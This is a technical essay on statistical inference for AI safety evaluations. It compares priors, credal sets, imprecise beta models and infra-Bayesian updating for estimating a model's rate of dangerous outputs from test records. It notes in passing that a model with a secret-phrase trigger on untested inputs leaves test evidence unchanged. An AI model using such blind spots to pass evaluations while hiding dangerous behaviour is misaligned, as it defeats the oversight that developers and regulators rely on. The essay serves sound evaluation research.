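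There are several default priors for a success rate p. The uniform prior gives equal weight to equal ranges of p. Jeffreys's prior puts more weight near 0 and 1, and its formula gives the same answer whether the analyst works with rates or log-odds. A third prior spreads the weight evenly over orders of magnitude, here from one in a million to 1.

| Prior | Below 1%, before testing | Below 1%, after 0 of 500 | Below 1%, after 1 of 500 | Below 0.1%, after 0 of 500 |
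|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 99.4% | 96.1% | 39% |
| Jeffreys | 6.4% | 99.8% | 98.2% | 68% |
| Even over orders of magnitude | 67% | 99.98% | 99.3% | 92% |

The defaults work well at the 1% threshold. They start far apart, but all give at least 96% for either record. An evaluator with no reason to expect a rate near the threshold could defend using any of them.

The priors no longer agree at a threshold of 0.1%. After the same 500 trials without a failure, the evaluator's confidence that the failure rate is below this threshold ranges from 39% to 92%, depending on the prior. The result from the third prior also depends on its lower limit. Extending that limit down to one in a billion raises the 92% to 96%, and 500 trials provide almost no evidence about whether to do so.

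None of these priors concentrates its weight near 1%, so their agreement at that threshold does not help the evaluator whose last model was measured at 0.8%. Luettgau and colleagues argue that a uniform prior is often unreasonable, because evaluators usually know something about how hard a test is and how similar models have performed.

### When the data swamp the prior

Many Bayesians worry little about the choice of prior because enough data should make it irrelevant. They are relying on consistency, which means that the posterior concentrates around the true distribution as observations accumulate. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) traces the first consistency result to Laplace. When a model has finitely many unknown parameters, the posterior is consistent, under regularity conditions, if the model is correct and the prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood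 of each possible parameter value. Statisticians call this condition on the prior Cromwell's rule.

A success rate is a single unknown number, so swamping works. Starting from even odds, the evaluator with the first row's weights is 99.9% sure of safety after about 240 clean trials, and the evaluator with the near-threshold weights gets there after about 1,230. That is slower, but affordable for many tests. (The near-threshold evaluator should have second thoughts before then. A model with a rate of at least 0.5% has only a 0.2% chance of producing 1,230 clean trials, so the record suggests that those weights were wrong.)

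Rare events can require more trials than it is feasible to run. The reference priors gave different conclusions about a rate of 0.1% after 500 trials, and for a rate of one in a million they would still differ by a comparable amount after about half a million trials. Littlewood and Strigini's engineer faced this problem, having to believe the million-hour figure before testing began.

Evidence cannot swamp the prior for inputs that the test never includes. If two hypotheses agree about every tested input but disagree about whether the model will comply with a secret phrase, they assign the same probability to every possible record. The Bayes factor is therefore exactly 1 after any number of trials, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds.

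A prior can link tested inputs to untested ones, but the strength of that link limits what the evaluator can learn. Suppose an evaluator tests a model only in English and wants to know its failure rate in other languages. She gives a 90% chance that the rate is the same everywhere. If it is not, she thinks English results are no evidence about the other languages, and she gives a 50% chance that the failure rate there is below 1%. Perfect results in English can raise her confidence that the rate in other languages is below 1% to at most 95% (90% plus half of the remaining 10%), because no English trial is evidence about whether the rates are the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly criticize HiBayES for never specifying the operational profile and implicitly assuming that the test data represent it.

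### Models with infinitely many unknowns

An evaluator may want to estimate more than a single success rate, such as the whole distribution of damage across outputs or a separate rate for every kind of prompt. The statistical model then has infinitely many unknowns, and a prior that seems to allow for every possibility can lead to the wrong answer no matter how much data the evaluator collects.

*Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (2025) explains a 1949 theorem by Doob: under mild conditions, the posterior is consistent for every possible truth except those in a set to which the prior gives probability zero. Freedman, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, considers this completely satisfactory if the truth is drawn at random with known probabilities. But if the truth is fixed and the statistician chose the prior for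 convenience, it matters a great deal which truths are in the exceptional set.

That set can be large. Freedman found that a posterior can be inconsistent even when the observations are whole numbers. He later proved that the pairs of truth and prior with acceptable long-run behaviour form a meagre set, which is negligible in a topological sense. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) recounts that some statisticians objected to his counterexample because building the bad prior requires knowing the truth in advance. A meagre set can also have high probability, so the theorem does not show that statisticians usually go wrong in practice.

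Later examples are closer to what people might do in practice. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) gives fairly natural cases in which estimates of a distribution's centre fail to converge on the truth. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) considers subjects who each have an endless list of yes-or-no features, with an average response that depends on those features in an unknown way. The prior mixes functions that use only the first feature, the first two, the first three and so on. If the functions at each level have a standard normal prior, the estimates converge on the truth whatever it is, but they usually do not with flat priors, which might seem more neutral. The features of a prompt form a similar list, so an evaluator modelling a success rate for each combination of features could face the same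 problem.

In *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, Linero (2026) describes an error he came across while reviewing someone else's work. In AI evaluation, the error would go as follows.

1. An evaluator gives each output a damage score on a continuous scale and wants to learn the distribution of scores. She starts with a guess H and uses a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions.
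2. A number α says how many observations the guess is worth. After N outputs, her estimate is a weighted average, with weight α/(α + N) on the guess and N/(α + N) on the observed scores. For any fixed α the data eventually win.
3. She doesn't know how much to trust her guess, so she puts a prior on α and lets the data determine it.
4. Distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process produce repeated values, and repeats are rarer when α is large. Real continuous scores never repeat. The model therefore treats the lack of repeats as evidence for a large α, and hence for the guess.
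5. The result depends on how quickly the prior on α falls off. With a half-normal prior, the data win. With an exponential prior of mean 1, the posterior converges on a mixture of 68% truth and 32% guess. With a half-Cauchy prior, which falls off slowly, it converges on the guess.

If 5% of outputs exceed a danger level but the guess was 0.1%, the evaluator with the half-Cauchy prior becomes increasingly certain, as she runs more tests, that the rate is 0.1%. This happens even though her prior obeys Cromwell's rule in the sense that it gives positive probability to distributions arbitrarily close to the truth.

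A stronger condition, due to Schwartz, rules this out by requiring the prior to give weight to distributions close to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse on average a distribution predicts the data than the truth does. The Dirichlet process fails this condition for continuous data because every distribution it generates is discrete. Linero suggests choosing α by how well the resulting estimate predicts held-out observations. An evaluator who only records whether each score exceeds the danger level also avoids the problem, because the only unknown is then a single rate.

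### When every hypothesis is false

The convergence theorems also assume that the true distribution is among those the evaluator considers. If it isn't, the evaluator's statistical model is misspecified. The posterior probabilities of the hypotheses considered still sum to one, so the evaluator can become certain of something false. Under regularity conditions, the posterior converges on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution.

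That hypothesis may fit ordinary results well and still be badly wrong about rare ones. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, give the example of a bell curve fitted to data from another distribution. The curve ends up with the correct mean and standard deviation, but it can understate the probability of an event six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of about 14 million. They concede that this case is extreme and that a moderate sample would expose it. A distribution that looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fatter tails is more worrying, because a sample of reasonable size may not reveal the difference.

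Misspecification can be impossible to detect from a pass-or-fail record. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 1.2% and the scorer misses 20% of successes, so the recorded rate is 0.96%. After enough trials, an evaluator who assumes a perfect scorer will be practically certain that the true rate is below 1%. Checking the statistical model against the record cannot reveal the error, because a safer model with a perfect scorer would produce the same record. Luettgau and colleagues compare statistical models by how well they predict new results, but that comparison cannot help when two statistical models make identical predictions.

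The evaluator could include the scorer's miss rate as another unknown, which would rightly make her less certain about the success rate. But the data then determine only the product of the success rate and the share of successes that the scorer catches. Unless she tests the scorer separately, her conclusion about the success rate will depend on her prior for the miss rate, however many trials of the model she runs.

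Small misspecifications generally cause only small errors when there are finitely many possible outcomes. For example, if someone picks a coin at random from 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads, then flips ten heads in a row, the chance that it is the always-heads coin is 91%. Slight mistakes about the number of coins or their fairness hardly change that answer. For continuous data, however, Owhadi and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small change to the model can produce almost any posterior conclusion. Every distribution gives the exact data a tiny probability, so a tiny change can take that probability away from the distributions that disagree with a chosen conclusion. The theorem describes the worst nearby model, which an analyst is unlikely to pick by accident, and it does not apply to a simple count of successes.

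### Limits of the rule and limits of the evidence

Critics of Bayesian methods sometimes blame Bayes' rule for limits of the evidence that no method could overcome. One can check this by asking whether another method can answer the same question from the same data without extra assumptions. For example, no method can learn from English trials how a model behaves in other languages unless something connects the two, and no method can reliably distinguish a rate of 0.9% from 1% with 500 trials.

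In Linero's example, by contrast, the observed share of scores above the danger level converges on the true share without any prior, so the evidence was sufficient and the prior made the inference fail. Such failures come from particular priors, and better ones exist.

The need for weights inside a set lies somewhere between these cases. The one-sided test avoids them only because it answers a different question. Any method needs a prior to give the probability that this model is below the threshold, because the same record should leave us less confident that it is if the model comes from a batch in which nearly all are dangerous. Bayes' rule also requires definite weights, which it turns into a precise probability. A figure of 96% looks the same whether the weights came from fifty similar models or from a default setting.

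### The case for a single prior

A committed Bayesian can answer much of this well. The Bayes factor for a clean record can be close to 1 only if the evaluator is nearly certain that the rate is extremely close to the threshold, and hardly anyone believes that. Once such priors are excluded, the disagreement may not matter. Even the near-threshold weights give a Bayes factor of 23 in favour of safety, so evaluators with even prior odds and quite different weights could all reach the same decision.

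The developer also has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision calls for a probability. If an evaluator's prior matches the mix of models she receives, then about 99% of the models she calls safe with 99% probability will be safe. A limit on false certification does not guarantee this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which uses frequentist methods for its own software, notes that practitioners already tend to misread confidence intervals as statements about probability. It also lists better-founded inference from small samples as an advantage of Bayesian methods.

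Bayesians can stop a test at any point without correcting for it, because the likelihood of a record doesn't depend on why the trials ended. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies Bayesian stopping to language model evaluations and uses HiBayES to compare shortened runs with full runs of 2,000 trials. However, a regulator may want a low rate of false certificates for every unsafe model, and Bayesian stopping doesn't guarantee this. Its error rate is averaged over the prior, and the rate for models just above the threshold can be much higher than that average.

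Bayesians can also reply to Diaconis and Freedman that Doob's theorem confines inconsistency to a set of truths to which the prior gives probability zero, so people whose priors express their beliefs need not expect it. According to *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification*, a purist who found a troubling exception would conclude that the stated prior had not been the true one. Adding prior weight to such exceptions can destroy consistency elsewhere. The reply works better for a person with considered opinions than for a laboratory using software defaults, and the prior in Linero's example came from an analyst trying to express ignorance.

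Luettgau and colleagues say that a stated prior is open to criticism, which seems to me a better argument for institutions. An outside reviewer can see that a standard normal prior on the log-odds is unsuitable for a 1% threshold, replace it and rerun the analysis. The reviewer can't do this with an unstated judgement that "the tests looked reassuring".

People still disagree about what an evaluator should do when several priors survive that criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes two views. Defenders of precise probabilities think people lack them only because their computing power and self-knowledge are limited. Their opponents, such as the philosopher Mark Kaplan, think that even an ideal reasoner may lack grounds for a single number, and that insisting on one fails to give "evidence its due". On Kaplan's view, an evaluator who can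 defend both the first and second rows of weights, but has no reason to prefer either, would do better to keep both and report the range from 96% to 99.99%.

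## Credal sets and how they are updated

An evaluator who can defend two priors and cannot choose between them can keep both, along with every weighted average of the two. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who developed this approach from the 1970s, called the result a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes his theory as requiring the set to contain at least one distribution, to be convex (to include all weighted averages of its members), and to change by conditioning when evidence arrives. Levi saw these averages as possible ways to settle a conflict between two opinions, and thought that someone who suspends judgement should not rule any of them out. Later writers usually also require the set to be closed, so that it includes its limits.

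The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the credal set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability of an event equals one minus the lower probability that it does not occur. After a clean record, Kaplan's evaluator reports probabilities of 96% and 99.99% for "below 1%". These are the lower and upper probabilities for the whole credal set, because an average of two priors gives a posterior probability between those the two priors give separately.

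Averaging two experts' probabilities can make two events dependent even when both experts consider them independent. Suppose one expert gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The equal-weight average gives a probability of 5/18 that both events happen, whereas independence would require 1/4. This dependence is useful with repeated trials, because someone who is unsure of the rate can learn about the next trial from the last one.

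### Sets of priors and sets of output distributions

In this field, "credal set" can mean either a set of priors, each of which spreads its weight over many possible success rates, or a set of output distributions, each of which completely describes how the model might behave.

A clean test record may leave the bounds given by a set of output distributions unchanged. Suppose the set contains a model with every fixed success rate from 0 to 10%, and trials are independent under each. A member with a rate of 5% keeps that rate after 500 trials without a success. Predictions from averages of these members do change with the evidence, but the extreme members set the bounds, so the interval for the probability of success on the next trial is 0 to 10% both before and after the test. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) describes the same effect with coloured balls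 from an urn. Drawing a red ball eliminates the member that gives red a probability of zero, and further red balls change nothing.

Clean trials move the weight of a prior over rates towards low rates. To get an informative answer from a clean record, the evaluator therefore needs a set of such priors, and has to constrain the weights each prior gives to different rates.

### Buying and selling prices

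Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) interprets the bounds as betting prices. Consider a contract that pays $100 if the model's rate is below 1%. The lower probability sets the highest price the evaluator would pay for the contract, and the upper probability sets the lowest price at which she would sell it. With bounds of 96% and 99.99%, she buys at $96 or less, sells at $99.99 or more, and does neither in between.

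Someone with a single probability for an event has only one price for a bet on it, so they are willing to take at least one side of every such bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this leaves no room for suspending judgement, which should include declining both sides. It also reports the philosopher Jon Williamson's objection that people may refuse a bet just because they want very favourable odds, so their refusals need not reveal what they believe.

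### The generalised Bayes rule

To update a credal set, the generalised Bayes rule applies Bayes' rule to each member separately. If L(p) is the likelihood of the record at rate p, the lower probability of "below 1%" after the test is

min over priors w in the set of [ ∫ L(p) w(p) dp over rates below 1% ] / [ ∫ L(p) w(p) dp over all rates ].

The upper probability is the corresponding maximum. If the set has no smallest or largest value, the bound is the limit that its members approach. Statisticians use the same calculation in robust Bayesian inference. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) traces one version to Wasserman, who called the set an envelope of priors.

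### The imprecise beta model

Walley's imprecise beta model is a simple set of priors for a success rate. It contains beta distributions, which *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014) describes by two numbers, a strength s and a mean t. The evaluator fixes s and includes every t between 0 and 1. Each prior acts like s earlier trials in which a share t were successes. After k successes in n real trials, the expected rate is

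(s × t + k) / (s + n).

Before testing, the set gives no information about the next trial, since its members give success any probability between 0 and 1. It also gives no information about whether the rate is below 1%. But its members all have the same strength s, which is enough for test results to narrow the range of probabilities.

With s = 2 and 500 clean trials, the expected rate is 2t/502, so the upper posterior mean is 2/502, or 0.40%. The lower probability that the rate is below 1% comes from priors with t close to 1. Their posteriors approach the beta distribution with parameters 2 and 500, which puts 96% of its weight below 1%. The upper probability remains 100%, because priors with t close to 0 already put almost all their weight on low rates.

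| s | Upper posterior mean, 0 of 500 | Lower probability of "below 1%", 0 of 500 | Lower probability of "below 1%", 1 of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 99.3% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 0.40% | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 0.99% | 57% | 39% |
| 10 | 1.96% | 3.4% | 1.5% |

At s = 10, the most pessimistic priors act like ten earlier successes. Combined with the 500 clean trials, that makes ten successes in 510 trials, a rate of about 2%, so under these priors the true rate is still more likely to be 1% or above than below it. To raise the lower probability of a rate below 1% to 95%, the evaluator needs 472 clean trials if s is 2 and about 1,560 if s is 10.

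### Choosing the strength of the priors

The conclusion depends heavily on s, so the evaluator needs a reason for choosing its value. *Robust Estimators under the Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, which covers the version for any number of outcomes, reports that Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2. With two outcomes, the set for s = 1 includes Jeffreys's prior and the set for s = 2 includes the uniform prior. Both priors are familiar defaults, but they may not suit dangerous capabilities.

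Agreement with the one-sided test is probably a better argument. At s = 1, the lower probability of "below 1%" is exactly one minus the p-value. With no successes, the lower probability is 99.3% and the p-value is 0.66%. With one success, they are 96.0% and 4.0%. A larger s makes the lower probability smaller, so an evaluator who fixes the number of trials, sets s to at least 1 and certifies only when the lower probability is at least 95% has a false-certification rate of at most 5%. This supports setting s to at least 1, but gives no reason to prefer 2 to 10.

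One can also choose s by deciding how quickly the priors should be updated. A prior's expected rate halves after s clean trials. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which concerns components that fail together for a shared reason, concludes that s = 2 makes updating too fast when nothing has failed. The same problem arises for an evaluator who expects a rate of 0.8% because the previous model had that rate. With s = 2, two clean trials halve her estimate and 50 reduce it to 0.03%, although a model with a rate of 0.8% passes all 50 trials 67% of the time.

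Choosing a small s is thus cautious when t can be anything up to 1, but reckless when the evaluator has narrowed t to low values. She could instead cap t at 0.8% and set s to 500. The lower probability of "below 1%" is then 73% before the test and 99% after a clean record. To defend these numbers, she would need data on how much success rates have changed between similar models. If the data support only a range for s, she can include the whole range in the credal set, much as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do for prior parameters in their model HIP-LLM.

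### Complete ignorance and imperfect scorers

It may seem more honest to include every possible prior, but then the evaluator can never learn. Suppose the rate is either 0.1% or 1%, and x is the prior probability of 0.1%. A clean record favours 0.1% by a factor of 92, so the posterior probability is

92x / (92x + 1 − x).

The posterior goes from 0 to 1 as x does. An evaluator who starts with the interval from 0 to 1 will therefore still have that interval after any number of trials, which philosophers call belief inertia.

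Walley accepted this result. He regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state of little practical use, and noted that priors close to it can still give reasonable answers. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Modest limits on x restore learning. If x is between 10% and 90%, the posterior runs from 91% to 99.9%. If x is between 1% and 99%, it runs from 48% to 99.99%, which is wide but still informative.

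The imprecise beta model represents near-ignorance, since it puts no limits on the probability of failure in the next trial but doesn't include every prior over failure rates. It learns only because its most pessimistic priors concentrate near a failure rate of 100%, where a clean trial is impossible. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) show in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* that the model can no longer learn this way when observations can be wrong. Their example is a medical test that sometimes gives a healthy result for a sick patient.

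In model evaluation, the scorer corresponds to the medical test. Suppose it misses 20% of successes. A model that succeeds every time then has a probability of 0.2^500, or about 1 in 10^349, of producing 500 recorded failures. The set still contains priors that put so much probability on rates near 100% that this record barely changes them. The upper expected rate therefore stays at 100%, and the lower probability that the rate is below 1% stays at zero. The same happens if the scorer misses only one success in a billion.

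Piatti and colleagues also consider applying the imprecise beta model to the recorded results and correcting for scorer errors afterwards, but this can produce impossible answers. If a scorer catches 80% of successes and wrongly flags 0.5% of failures, even a harmless AI model has an expected recorded success rate of 0.5%. When no successes are recorded, the imprecise beta model with s = 2 can give an expected recorded rate of at most 0.4%, and correcting it gives a negative success rate. Analysts usually ignore scorer errors, and Piatti and colleagues admit that this has given useful results in applications even though it is hard to justify.

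They propose excluding the most extreme priors, which allowed learning in preliminary experiments, but worry that any cut-off would be arbitrary. In the example with the 20% miss rate, however, the cut-off hardly matters. With s = 2, the lower probability of "below 1%" is about 91% whether the evaluator limits t to 99% or to 99.9999%. The priors that block learning have means that differ from 1 only after more than 300 decimal places. Few evaluators would defend being so certain that a model nearly always succeeds, and reading a few transcripts would be enough to dismiss that certainty.

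Uncertainty about the scorer is a more serious difficulty. If the scorer might miss up to 32% of successes, the lower probability falls to about 85%. If it might miss all of them, the clean record may provide no evidence, and the lower probability is zero again. Limiting t cannot fix this, which is another reason to test the scorer on known successes.

### Evidence that widens the interval

New evidence can also widen an interval, an effect called dilation. Seidenfeld and Wasserman analysed it in 1993, and Roger White renewed philosophers' interest in it with a puzzle he published in 2010. A version of White's puzzle can be built from a single trial.

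1. A clerk knows whether the trial was a success. He secretly tosses a fair coin, reports the result correctly if it lands heads, and reports the opposite if it lands tails.
2. The evaluator knows nothing about the model, so her probability x that the trial was a success can be anything from 0 to 1. Her probability of heads is exactly 1/2.
3. The clerk reports a success. Either the coin landed heads and the trial succeeded, with probability x/2, or it landed tails and the trial failed, with probability (1 − x)/2.
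4. The probability of heads given this report is therefore x, which can be anything from 0 to 1. If the clerk had reported a failure, it would have been 1 − x, which can also be anything from 0 to 1.

Whatever the clerk reports, the probability of heads goes from exactly 1/2 to completely imprecise. White objects that if someone knows in advance that she will end up with the wide interval, she should already have it. Defenders reply that the two reports lead to different sets of distributions, even though both sets give the same interval for heads. Each distribution in the original set also updates consistently, since its probability of heads before the report is the average of its probabilities after the two possible reports. The report is evidence about the coin for anyone with an opinion about the trial, and the evaluator has not settled on one.

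This reply seems sound, but dilation still has a drawback. The statistician I. J. Good showed that free information never makes decisions worse on average for someone with a single prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dilation undermines this result to some extent, although Bradley and Steele argue that part of it survives. An evaluator who adds results from a scorer of unknown reliability could be less able to reach a conclusion than before.

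A wider interval can be a useful sign that prior expectations conflict with the data. Suppose an evaluator expects a rate of 0.8% but is unsure how strongly to hold that expectation, so she lets the prior strength s range from 10 to 1,000. If she sees 4 successes in 500 trials, her updated expected rate is 0.8% for every s. If she sees 25 successes, it ranges from 2.2% to 4.9%. A single prior would give one number in both cases, which would hide the conflict.

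### The argument for sharp probabilities

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga argues that imprecise probabilities permit irrational choices. In his example, adapted here, someone is offered two bets, one after the other, on whether a model's rate is below 1%. Bet A loses $10 if it is and wins $15 if it isn't. Bet B wins $15 if it is and loses $10 if it isn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But if the probability that the rate is below 1% can be anything from 0 to 1, the expected value of each bet ranges from −$10 to $15, so refusing both seems permissible.

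Elga claimed that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities could rule out refusing both bets. Critics produced one that does, as he acknowledged in an erratum. Bradley and Steele point out that this rule has odd consequences in other cases, and defend rules that permit refusing both bets. They add that an argument like Elga's would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong. His argument is in any case about how to act on an interval, which a credal set alone doesn't settle.

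The problem is also smaller once the evaluator has some evidence. After a clean record with s = 2, the probability of "below 1%" lies between 96% and 100%. Bet A then has an expected value between −$10 and −$9, and bet B has one between $14 and $15. Refusing A and accepting B is therefore the better choice under every member of the set.

Imprecise probabilities are also hard to score in a way that rewards honesty. This objection is less famous, but it may matter more to an institution that wants to check its evaluators. When forecasters give single probabilities, the institution can use a scoring rule under which they expect their best score only if they report what they believe. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule whose score is a single number has this property for imprecise probabilities. Researchers have proposed weaker requirements, but an institution cannot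 apply its usual scoring rule to intervals and expect honest reports.

Critics also ask why the set of priors should have exact boundaries, since s = 2 is itself a precise choice. An evaluator could put weights on the members of the set, but averaging over these weights would produce a single prior again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pragmatic answer that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires. For a safety test, this would mean widening the set until adding other reasonable priors no longer changes the decision, or until the decision clearly depends on the prior.

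### Other update rules

*Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) argues that no single operation should be called the update for imprecise probabilities. There is still a good case for conditioning every member of the credal set, because the seven postulates in *Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2009) together imply it. Without the last postulate, exactly one other rule is possible: constraining, which keeps only the members that gave the observation a probability of 1.

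Constraining makes sense if the evaluator learns a fact about the distribution itself, such as a proof that a filter blocks every dangerous output. It is unsuitable for random trials. A clean trial is certain only if the model's probability of performing the dangerous act is zero, so constraining on a single clean trial would lead the evaluator to conclude that the model never performs the act.

A milder alternative discards priors that predicted the data badly. Wilson and Cattaneo have proposed rules of this kind, which can overcome inertia. Suppose the evaluator again starts from complete ignorance about whether the rate is 0.1% or 1%. If she discards every prior that gave the clean record less than 10% of the probability that the best prior gave it, the lower probability of the 0.1% rate rises from zero to 90%. With a cut-off of 1%, however, she discards no priors and the lower probability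 stays at zero, because even a prior that puts all its weight on the 1% rate gives the record 1.08% of the best prior's probability.

In the imprecise beta model with s = 10, the 1% cut-off raises the lower probability of "below 1%" from 3% to 99%. The choice of cut-off can therefore matter as much as the choice of s. The rule also uses the data twice, first to select the priors and then to update them, so the evaluator would have to check the rule's false-certification rate separately.

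Dempster's rule comes from the theory of belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed to measure how far evidence supports a claim. Each belief function gives the lower probabilities of some set of distributions. Dempster's rule updates the upper probability of a claim by dividing the upper probability that the claim and the evidence are both true by the upper probability of the evidence. *Updating Sets of Probabilities* relates this to a rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler, which conditions only the distributions in the set that gave the evidence its highest probability.

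Conditioning every member of a credal set can give a very different answer from Dempster's rule. Suppose that 30 of 90 models are dangerous, and each of the other 60 is harmless and specialises in either translation or arithmetic, in unknown proportions. An evaluator picks a model at random, and a perfect test shows that it is not a translation model. If all 60 harmless models specialise in translation, the chosen model is certainly dangerous. If they all specialise in arithmetic, the probability of danger is 1/3. Conditioning every member therefore gives the interval from 1/3 to 1. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/3 because it keeps only the mix of specialities that made the test result most likely, and so ignores every mix in which danger is more probable.

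### Infra-Bayesian updating

All these methods can fail if the true environment lies outside every hypothesis. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with someone who predicts coin flips by assuming the coin has a fixed bias. If the flips alternate between heads and tails, the prediction settles at 50%, which is a reasonable approximation. But if the runs double in length, with one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the predictions never settle. At the end of each long run, the predictor gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that will not appear in the next run.

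An agent acting in the real world can't model it completely, because the world contains the agent and is more complex than anything the agent can compute. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's research on AI alignment, therefore uses sets of probability distributions as hypotheses. Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the example of an agent that may be unable to learn the whole environment but can still learn that every other bit is zero. The hypothesis is then the set of all distributions with that property, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set.

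The framework can also combine ordinary probabilities with uncertainty that has no weights. The evaluator who tested only in English reached her limit of 95% by assigning a 90% chance that the failure rate is the same in every language and, if it isn't, a 50% chance that it is below 1% in the other languages. If she has no basis for the 50%, she can replace it with the full range from 0 to 100%, and her conclusion becomes an interval from 90% to 100%.

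*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives another argument for credal sets, using an example in which an opponent exploits an agent with a single prior. The opponent, Omega, knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions, can predict how the agent will answer each, and chooses which one to ask. Each correct answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the agent wins $1.10 if it is right and loses $1 if it is wrong. A Bayesian agent that assumes Omega's choice of question is unrelated to the agent's answers will accept the bet. The agent has a 25% chance of being right on both questions, and otherwise Omega asks one it will get wrong, so it loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian agent allows for every way Omega might choose, and declines. A Bayesian agent could also decline if it included the hypothesis that Omega chooses adversarially. That hypothesis would be natural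 in security testing, where attackers choose inputs on which a model fails, but the evaluator has to think of it first.

Diffractor and Vanessa found that conditioning every member of a set can make an agent abandon its own best plan. In their example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin landed tails, whatever it says. If the coin landed heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has no probabilities for the two environments. Saying "tails" when the coin lands tails is clearly best, which leaves two plans:

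| What the agent says when the coin lands heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the better plan is to say "tails". If the coin lands heads and the agent conditions both environments on this, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. Neither answer guarantees more than 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. Conditioning has discarded the fact that the tails branch would have been worth more in COPY than in REVERSE HEADS.

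The infra-Bayesian update keeps a record of that value. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write each member of the set as a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale and b is an offset. The member values a reward function f at λ × E[f] + b, with the expectation taken under μ. When the agent makes an observation L, the pair changes as follows:

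(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

L is 1 for histories that match the observation and 0 for the rest, and g is the total reward from a history. The update keeps the part of μ on histories that match the observation and adds the expected reward from the other histories to the offset. The agent then rescales the set so that a reward of 0 is worth 0 and a reward of 1 is worth 1. In the coin example, the offset is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. Before rescaling, saying "heads" guarantees 0.25 and saying "tails" guarantees 0.5, as in the original plan. If the set has only one relevant member, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

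Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. They report that, in an environment with unweighted uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents, where regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy. Their implementation handles only problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state, so the experiment is far from a test of a frontier model.

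The main difficulty for an evaluator is that the update depends on g. What a clean record means depends on what she would have gained or lost if it had contained successes, so she cannot report it as a probability that people with different stakes can use. The two updates still agree in the simplest release decision, where the developer would withhold the model after any success and withholding has the same value under every member. In that case, the offsets don't affect whether releasing is better than withholding. They can matter if a failed test leads to repairs or retesting whose value differs between members.

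Even when the hypotheses are sets, the truth can lie outside all of them. For example, if an evaluator assumes that the scorer misses at most 32% of successes but it actually misses 95%, the truth lies outside her set, and even her worst-case conclusion may be too optimistic.

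## Reliability bounds from sets of priors

To use the imprecise beta model, an evaluator has to defend a value for the prior strength s, and few people have an opinion about that number. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have a method with a more familiar input, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the belief she can defend, such as "I am 90% sure this system never fails". The credal set then contains every prior that agrees with this statement, and a theorem identifies the one that gives the worst conclusion after the tests.

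### From a partial belief to a worst case

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, trace the problem to the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Its protection software was supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough for the plant as a whole. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of one in 10,000, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as the true figure.

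Bishop and colleagues ask when such reasoning is valid. Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y, and says nothing else. In the worst prior that fits, the remaining probability x sits at a failure rate of 100%, and the rest sits at y. The expected failure rate is then

x + y − xy.

To treat one in 1,000 as true on this basis, the assessor would need to be 99.91% sure of one in 10,000.

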